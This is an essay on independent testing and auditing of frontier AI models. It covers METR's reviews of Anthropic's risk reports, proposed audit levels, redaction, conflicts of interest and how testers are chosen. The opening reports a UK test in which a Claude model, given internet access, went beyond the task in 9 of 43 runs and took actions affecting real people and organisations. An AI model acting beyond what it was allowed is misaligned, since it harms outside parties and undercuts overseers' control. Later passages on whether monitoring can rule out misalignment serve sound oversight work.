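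A UK test of Claude Mythos 5 led to a much more visible response. The AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and live internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its report on 4 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made since this and three other incidents. Anthropic published its analysis of the nine runs in October.

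The case also shows why outside testers that handle models without safeguards need good security of their own. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was its standard practice at the time, but it no longer does so by default. In the three other incidents, Claude models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that more access can help an outside reviewer find weaknesses that the public evidence doesn't reveal, though readers may be unable to check those findings. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the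 company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is judged low-risk mainly because its capabilities are limited, that conclusion will not last long. A more capable model would need a new review.

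In November METR published a second set of findings, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The terms had changed by then, as you can see by comparing three documents: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026); *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026); and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

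| | October review | November assessment and review |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | An internal version of the report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
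| METR's conclusion | Risk probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment | Catastrophic risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR saw much more in November, but its readers saw a smaller share of the evidence it relied on, so they had to trust its judgement more. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's objection that nobody can build standards on private judgement is therefore stronger when evaluators get deeper access, unless the company also agrees to publish more.

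### The January 2026 audit proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for making such reviews routine. Under this plan, independent auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and would judge each company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

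The plan defines four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a light review from a thorough one. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all frontier developers. At level 2, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. A conclusion like METR's, which depends on a model's present abilities, would therefore lapse if those abilities changed too much to support it.

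The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. The last category would include emotional dependence, which developers' safety frameworks handle badly. The audits would not cover energy use or the treatment of data workers. Auditing against best practice would also do little about a property that the whole industry neglects, because there would be no practice to compare the company with.

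Audits also wouldn't give buyers a common score. Two companies could both pass at level 2 after completely different tests. A shared suite would still be better for comparing models, and it costs less because it doesn't require access to a company's records.

Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that could win business from the plan, so the case for auditing deserves the same scrutiny as developers' arguments against it.

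### Cost and secrecy

Thorough reviews need skilled people, who are scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes five people two months. Reviewing each of the 139 models that Baack and colleagues counted in 2025 would take about 116 people working full-time for a year, while reviewing each of the 11 developers twice a year would take about 18. This is a good reason to audit companies as a whole, as Brundage and colleagues propose, and to order an extra review only after a major change or an incident. Automated tests could cover the releases in between.

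Secrecy is a harder problem because developers don't want to hand over their models or research plans, and testers don't want their questions to end up in training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that tries to address this with cryptographically secure environments. In principle, such an environment can run private questions on a private model without revealing either to the other side. This suits a benchmark with fixed questions, but it wouldn't help an investigator who needs to read internal messages or interview staff.

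For that kind of work, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted one. Anthropic said its redactions in November were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would probably allow many of them as protection of intellectual property. But those conditions also limit how long redactions can last. Research plans lose their value quickly in this industry, so a company could publish much of the evidence a year later without helping its competitors much.

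### Money, friends and the next invitation

Critics say today's evaluators are too close to the companies they test. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced links among AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk.

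Some of these links are substantial. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the non-profit's revenue in 2025 came from employees of Anthropic and another 6% from employees of OpenAI, as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce gives no funder editorial control, had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and keeps staff with a significant financial interest in a developer away from tests of that developer's systems. Even so, an organisation that could lose a third of its income has a reason to avoid offending its donors, whether or not they ask for anything.

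Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies several gaps in AEF-1, the forum's 19-page standard for independence. On employment, it covers only jobs that staff hold with the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses recent jobs and pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but "No" was still the correct answer on the form for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the standard required.

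AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still owns a stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could still assess OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but with a stricter rule, readers wouldn't have to wonder whether it does.

These links show that companies could influence evaluators, but not that they have. METR published conclusions that were uncomfortable for Anthropic, which is evidence against the crudest version of the charge, but an evaluator with no such ties might still have been harsher. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have worked at a developer or know people who do, so banning all connections would exclude much of the available expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose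 compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. Both measures are inexpensive and would close the most obvious gaps in AEF-1.

Developers have more direct leverage over evaluators through control of access than through donations. Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic, partly because it is understaffed and has close social ties to AI companies, but also because Anthropic can withdraw the authority it grants. An evaluator that publishes a damning report may not get access to the next model. Bank supervisors don't face this problem because banks can't make them leave. Voluntary conditions like the forum's can make retaliation embarrassing, but only a legal right of access would remove the threat.

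Government institutes don't depend on donors, but they too need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release unless a law gives them access. People who test released models need that cooperation least. A company can't easily stop someone with an ordinary account from testing a model for bias or proficiency in Hindi, though it could ban accounts or write terms of use that discourage such tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for researchers who test in good faith.

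### Taking the choice of tester away from developers

Developers may gain from choosing their testers even if every tester is honest. Suppose five equally careful auditors would each score a company's safeguards out of 100, and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A company that could predict which auditor would give the highest score would score 4.7 points higher on average than if it were assigned one at random. A developer can build a lead in the same way by publishing only its best benchmark results.

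An intermediary could remove that advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to provide accreditation and funding and to protect evaluators' independence. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the testers, testers would not lose their next contract for writing a critical report. Insurers could also fund tests, as they do for crash tests at IIHS. They have a reason to want accurate results because they pay for harms, but only for the harms their policies cover.

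Different organisations could do different parts of the work. A public body could decide what to test and take suggestions from people the existing tests overlook, such as speakers of smaller languages. Specialists could write the questions, as SecureBio did for virology, and at least two testers could run them to catch each other's mistakes. Embedded evaluators would handle the properties that nobody can measure from outside. An ordinary accounting firm could check the figures on energy use and data workers' pay, which are already in company records.
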